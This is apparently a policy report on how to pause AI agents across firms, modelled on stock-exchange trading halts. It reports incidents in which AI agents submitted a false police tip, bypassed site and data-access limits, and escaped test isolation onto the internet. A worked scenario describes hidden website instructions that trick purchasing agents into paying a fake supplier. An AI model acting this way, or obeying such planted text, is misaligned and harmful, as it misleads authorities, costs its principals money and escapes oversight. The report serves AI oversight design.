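On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026).

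Pausing the model after it submitted the form would not have helped. Someone would have had to block the submission or quickly withdraw the tip, which is closer to cancelling a trade than halting a market. The tip seems to have done little harm because the police had marked it as spam, but they called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have spent weeks on it before anyone corrected it.

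Victims often have no way to notice these actions. According to Fortune, none of the organisations affected by the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. In one case, harmful software was available for only about an hour, but 15 real systems installed it.

Anthropic published the Philadelphia case and others on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds, including submitting sensitive forms and working around limits on data access. Some involved government websites, and the company notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered these cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

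Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. This discretionary halt, like the SEC's short-selling ban, stopped only one kind of activity. It covered every internal evaluation, including ones that had caused no trouble, but did not affect customers' agents. The choice was cautious and its drawbacks were fairly small, because most of them fell on Anthropic itself.

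### Which halt decisions have an answer

Most of the decisions involved in a trading halt are now at least partly settled for agents inside a large AI company, but almost none are settled for cases where an agent's actions cross from one company to another.

A company clearly has the *power to act* on agents it runs itself. If it finds someone else's agent on its systems, it can block the agent there, but it has no recognised official to ask for a wider stop, because nobody has the role for agents that the primary listing exchange has for stocks.

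OpenAI is writing rules that will define what makes a case serious enough to act on, the response required at each level of severity, and who may pause an activity. These are one company's rules, and a firm that rents an OpenAI model to run an agent need not adopt them.

*Width* is largely a technical question for now. In July, OpenAI could not stop all the relevant work at once because it had not found every copy. The tools it is building should help. Across companies, nobody decides whether to stop one agent, every agent using a given model, or every agent doing a certain kind of task.

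There is no general answer to how long a pause can last. OpenAI's 30-minute limit applies to how long staff may take to decide, not to how long the pause lasts. An AI company that pauses its own tests can leave the length open, but a customer whose business depends on an agent would want something like the SEC's ten-day limit.

OpenAI has improved how it restarts models since July. It now brings them back one type of work at a time, with restricted network access and extra monitoring, and it plans to name who must approve the restart. Nobody has comparable rules for undoing what an agent did before the stop.

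*Review* depends mostly on the company's consent. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, gave its investigators more than a thousand transcripts and did not pay for the work, although it provided free use of its models. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. OpenAI's own response was outside their remit, so the stopping times in the table come only from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

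A court may eventually examine the response without OpenAI's consent. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. An obvious place for the court to start would be the 27 June decision not to stop the test.

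## Designing an authority to pause AI agents

Central bankers, AI researchers and legislators have proposed ways to pause AI agents at many firms at once, which nobody has the power to do today. Several proposals draw on exchanges' circuit breakers, and most are clearer about what should trigger a pause than about who should end it.

### Proposals since 2025

The idea closest to a trading halt comes from the Bank of England, which is still deciding whether such a measure is needed. In *Agents of change*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could worsen a market panic if they responded in similar ways to the same events. The Bank is experimenting with simulations to learn which features of agents make them move as a herd, working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden said this work could also explore "whether guardrails are needed,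 analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She noted that trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

An ordinary trading halt already applies to AI agents, so a special circuit breaker for them would add the most if it could stop the faulty agents while letting other traders continue.

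Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported in September that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted a kill switch for AI. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous AI could amplify volatility, and examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

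*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes three layers of oversight for markets in which AI agents deal with one another. Automated monitors would enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity. A second automated system could temporarily pause an account or transaction while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases.

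Three months later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) added circuit breakers. The warning signs would include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The first response might be a higher fee or a speed limit for those agents, and the last would be a pause on all non-essential activity. Full activity would resume only after the problem had been analysed, classified and, if necessary, contained. This design assumes a market whose builders control every entrance and register every agent to a legal owner. Agents that already buy, send messages and run code on the open internet operate outside such a market.

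*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) suggests that regulators of safety-critical areas could require AI systems to pause, or to return to an earlier strategy, when interactions between them pass set thresholds. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes tools that would make this easier. An agent ID could link an agent to the helper agents it creates. A separate "agent channel" would let a website or payment service shut out agents in an emergency while people kept using it.

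In July 2026 two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Tsipursky, 2026, *Why AI Needs Brakes Before It Can Go Faster*). If there were a serious risk that people would lose control of such a system, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency measures. That test suits a dangerous model better than a group of ordinary agents that have started to amplify one another's mistakes.

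*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) offers the fullest legal plan. It proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could do so, an emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on, and a right for supervisors to see the evidence. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for the study, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, so a new legal power alone would not have been enough.

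### How far the comparison with trading holds

#### An exchange that others follow

Agents have no equivalent of a stock's listing exchange. Tomašev and colleagues point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that when agents have many different owners, perhaps nobody can see the whole system.

A model developer or a large platform could fill the role, but only for the agents it can reach. Firms could instead, whichever models they use, give the power by contract to a coordinating office. Central control risks what Tomašev and colleagues call capture, in which a powerful company or the agents themselves gain influence over the office and disable it.

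If each firm must decide alone whether to pause its AI agents, the first to pause loses business to those that carry on, so all of them may wait.

#### A price that everyone can see

Exchanges can write simple triggers because everyone watches the same prices. Agents that book travel, write code and pay invoices share no such measure. Agents that do the same job are easier to monitor because their firms can count the same things, such as orders requested and orders placed. Without shared figures, a trigger can protect one firm, but problems between firms are discovered only when a person reports them. Even in finance, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes, the tools for managing system-wide risk address human failures, not failures that arise between agents.

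#### Members with names

Unlike an exchange, which knows which brokers it has admitted, many firms do not know which agents they are running, so they could not pause all of them. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unknown agents in their systems in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Waxell has a commercial interest in the problem.

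IDs that tie agents to their legal owners would help, although the standards are new. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) cites one protocol for agent identity that was still a draft in June 2026. In the meantime, sellers and payment services could refuse large transactions from agents without an ID. If they don't, a pause will bind only the firms that volunteer, which are probably the more careful ones.

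#### A standard way to restart

An auction can restart trading in a stock because the waiting orders all have the same form, a quantity and usually a price, but interrupted AI agents may be halfway through thousands of different tasks, some of which they have passed to other agents. Perez surveyed 40 laws, frameworks and company policies on AI. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully covered how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

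Staff have a good reason to put off pausing an agent if they can't restart it safely. Software that saves the agent's progress at regular points could help make a safe restart possible.

#### Decades of law

Statutes and court rulings define what an exchange may do, and often protect it when it makes a mistake. Firms that run agents could begin with a contract, much as exchanges relied on their own rules before Congress regulated them. The NYSE, for example, banned short sales in 1931, three years before the Securities Exchange Act.

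A contract cannot bind outsiders, though, and may not protect the coordinating office from their lawsuits. Without the legal protection that the LME had, an office might wait until it was certain before ordering a pause, and miss the minutes when a pause would have helped most.

### What a pause can break

When an exchange halts a stock, an unfilled order waits. An agent's task may have many steps, and stopping between two of them can be worse than letting the agent finish. For example, if an agent moving a clinic's appointments to a new system is stopped after deleting the old entries but before creating the new ones, those appointments will be missing from the calendar.

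Chemical plants have the same problem. Perez explains that an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut a plant down in a set order. The equivalent for an agent is to finish or reverse its current step, save a record of its progress and start nothing new. A faulty agent may not follow that instruction, so its operator also needs a way to disable its passwords and block its payments from outside.

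Other services may depend on the agent. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* advises companies to design systems so that business processes keep running when a vendor has to go offline. Breeden similarly raised the possibility of one bank taking over another's basic functions after a cyberattack, citing a Ukrainian programme from 2022 as a precedent.

A backup agent helps only if it does not share the fault. If both agents run on the same model, the backup may repeat the mistake or be covered by the same pause. For essential work such as ordering medicines, a person who phones suppliers from a list may be the safer backup, provided the firm has kept someone who knows how to do the job.

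### The case for controls before failure

Some critics think circuit breakers are a poor model for controlling AI agents. The Governance Institute, for example, argues that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability. It wants organisations to limit an agent's authority, give it only the access it needs and test these limits before deployment.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) makes the argument mathematically. When many agents use the same underlying model, separating them into groups can make it harder for a failure to spread between them, but a flaw in the model can still affect all of them at once. In the analysis, only preventing the flaw or ending their shared dependence on the model reduces that risk.

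The trading cases partly support the critics. A basic check on outgoing orders would have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss, and better overnight staffing could have let the LME act hours earlier. A pause also comes after some harm has happened.

But controls can fail too, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents got out onto the internet despite its plan to isolate them. The critics are probably right that a firm should fund controls first, and a firm should not be able to use a pause button as an excuse for weak controls. A coordinating office could prevent this by admitting only firms that meet minimum standards. Much of the equipment is the same anyway, since both controls and pauses require a list of the firm's agents, limits on their access and records of their actions.

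### Six choices for 10,000 purchasing agents

Suppose 40 firms together use 10,000 AI agents to buy supplies. The firms sign a contract that lets a small office pause purchases. Every agent has an ID tied to its firm. Every minute, the firms report to the office how many purchases their staff and stock systems requested and how many orders the agents placed, for each type of product.

This is an easy case, because the agents do similar work and their owners have agreed to take part. Someone still has to decide each of the questions that officials face in a trading halt.

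#### Who decides

An automatic trigger works at any hour, and calls from worried customers can't influence it. But a person can telephone a firm, hear an innocent explanation and end a needless pause. The office therefore lets software start a pause but requires a named duty official to confirm it. The official works for the office, not for one of the firms or a model developer. If the official does not answer within a minute, the software calls a deputy.

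The office also reverses the LME's arrangement, in which junior staff could remove the price bands without permission but needed it to halt trading. The duty official can order a pause alone but needs a second official's agreement to weaken the trigger. Each firm can still stop its own agents at any time.

#### What starts a pause

The software pauses orders for a type of product when agents place more than five times as many orders in a minute as their firms requested. The automatic pause is fast, and firms know the rule in advance. An official can also start a pause when orders are below that threshold, because a complaint from a supplier may reveal a problem that the order counts don't show.

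Tomašev and colleagues warn that advanced agents may learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, and recommend hidden, changing thresholds. But a firm cannot plan for a rule it doesn't know, or easily challenge a pause based on one. The office uses a published trigger that can stop orders and hidden checks that only alert the official, who must give a reason before stopping anything.

#### How wide

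Software applies the same pause to every firm, which prevents favouritism, but it cannot identify where a fault began. A person can narrow the pause once they find the source. At first, the pause covers new orders for one type of product at all 40 firms. Agents can still pay for earlier purchases and arrange deliveries, and staff can order by hand.

A narrow pause may shift the problem to other products. If agents cannot buy cardboard boxes, they may rush to buy plastic crates, so the software also monitors close substitutes. For medicines and other urgent supplies on a list the firms agreed on beforehand, the trigger only alerts an official.

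#### How long

The first pause lasts five minutes, enough for a few telephone calls. It then lapses unless the official has confirmed it in writing and given a reason. Software can reliably end a pause on time, and a person can judge how long a repair will take.

The written reason is meant to make the official think. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. An official who only has to press "confirm" might trust an automated system in the same way.

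A confirmed pause can last up to two hours from its start. To renew it, the official needs new facts, as the SEC does after *Sloan*. A second fault would count, but an unfinished search for the first would not. This is stricter than the DeepMind proposal, under which a pause could continue until the analysis was finished. The stricter rule pushes the office to investigate quickly, but agents might be restarted while they are still faulty.

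A temporary cap reduces that risk. If a pause ends before an official has cleared the agents, they can place only one order per request until an official clears them or 24 hours pass.

#### How to restart

Engineers have to decide whether a repair deals with the cause. Once they decide that it does, software is good at bringing back a few agents at a time and stopping again if orders jump.

Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in roughly this way after the government order of June 2026. According to Perez, Anthropic trained software to block the security bypass that had prompted the order, and access came back in stages until the model was available worldwide on 1 July. Before the purchasing agents resume, they must also check current prices and stock, since an order they prepared before the pause may no longer make sense.

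#### Who reviews

An automatic trigger's records are easier to compare than an official's decisions, but an official can answer questions about a pause. A panel of buyers, suppliers and outside engineers would therefore review the official's reasons after every pause and publish its findings within a month. It would also study serious failures in which nobody ordered a pause, because officials might otherwise avoid criticism by doing nothing.

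Suppliers have a seat on the panel because they lose sales during a pause even though they did not sign the contract. Elliott was in a similar position when the LME cancelled Elliott's nickel trades, because it was not a member of the exchange. Any firm or supplier can ask the panel to end a confirmed pause early.

### Testing the design

#### A false alarm

The firms normally request 100 cardboard box purchases a minute, worth about $500 each. One morning a fire closes the largest box maker, and the agents sensibly split each request among six smaller suppliers. They place 600 orders in the minute to 9:01, six times the number of requests, and the software pauses box orders.

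The duty official sees that the total quantity of boxes on order is normal and ends the pause at 9:03. By then about 200 requests, worth $100,000, have waited for up to two minutes. Most of the firms lose nothing, but a buyer outside the scheme may have bought the last boxes available at a good price.

The agents are still splitting their orders, so the trigger would fire again a minute later. The official must not simply switch it off. With a second official's agreement, the official changes the trigger for the rest of the day so that it compares the quantity ordered with the quantity requested. The review panel later makes this change permanent. The original rule measured the wrong thing, much like the US triggers of 1997, which counted points instead of percentages.

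If both officials had missed their calls, the pause would have lapsed at 9:06 after delaying 500 requests. The cap would then have stopped agents from splitting orders, making boxes harder to find, but agents could still have bought some.

#### A runaway loop

Some weeks later, 12 of the firms install an update that makes their agents buy spare boxes whenever a supplier's stock runs low. Each purchase lowers the stock further, so the other agents buy more. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar case on Amazon in 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other until both prices for a biology textbook reached $24 million.

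In the invented case, the number of orders doubles every minute. The extra orders are the same size as normal ones, so the number of boxes doubles too.

| Minute ending | Orders requested | Orders placed | Total unwanted orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10:02 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 10:03 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 10:04 | 100 | 800 | 1,100 |

The software starts a pause at 10:04, when the agents have placed about $550,000 of unwanted orders. If a person had needed until 10:10 to notice and stop them, and orders had kept doubling, the total would have been about $51 million. The suppliers would probably have run out of boxes first, but the shortage would have hurt every other buyer.

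The official calls two firms, learns that nobody asked for the extra boxes, and confirms the pause at 10:07. Engineers find the update at 11:00 and remove it. They test 100 agents, then restart 1,000 at 11:30 and the rest 15 minutes later.

Pausing the agent leaves its unwanted orders in place. Chan and colleagues discuss "rollbacks", which undo an agent's actions, but warn that easy reversals could make firms careless about supervising their agents. The contract therefore treats cancellation as a separate decision. A firm can cancel boxes that have not shipped, but must pay the supplier's costs.

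If the engineers had found nothing by 12:04, the official could not have used the same reason to renew the pause. The agents would have restarted under the cap of 100 orders a minute, which would have kept the loop from growing. If the same fault had then appeared in orders for packing tape, that would have been a new fact and could have justified pausing tape orders.

#### A failure the trigger cannot see

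A fraudster sets up a fake box supplier and hides instructions on its website that trick agents into treating it as approved. The agents send it two of every 100 orders. The firms requested these purchases in normal quantities, so the trigger does not fire.

At $500 an order, the firms lose $1,000 a minute, or $600,000 over a ten-hour working day. After three days and $1.8 million in losses, staff at two firms notice that their boxes have not arrived and call the office. The official pauses orders to that supplier at all 40 firms and asks their banks to hold any payments that have not gone through. The other 38 firms had not noticed the problem, and without the shared authority each would have had to discover it separately.

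A simple rule limiting the ordering software to suppliers on a list that staff maintained would have made the hidden instructions ineffective and prevented the whole loss. This case best supports the critics' argument, because the pause worked as designed and still came three days late.

Some harms build up too gradually for a pause to help much. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to collude, which raised prices for drivers. The purchasing agents could cause a different problem if they all ran on one model that favoured suppliers with many online reviews. Each firm might pass its own fairness checks while new suppliers lost customers at all 40 firms. Pausing the agents would stop the few orders those suppliers still received. To help them, the panel would need to compare records across the firms and get the agents' selection rules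 changed.
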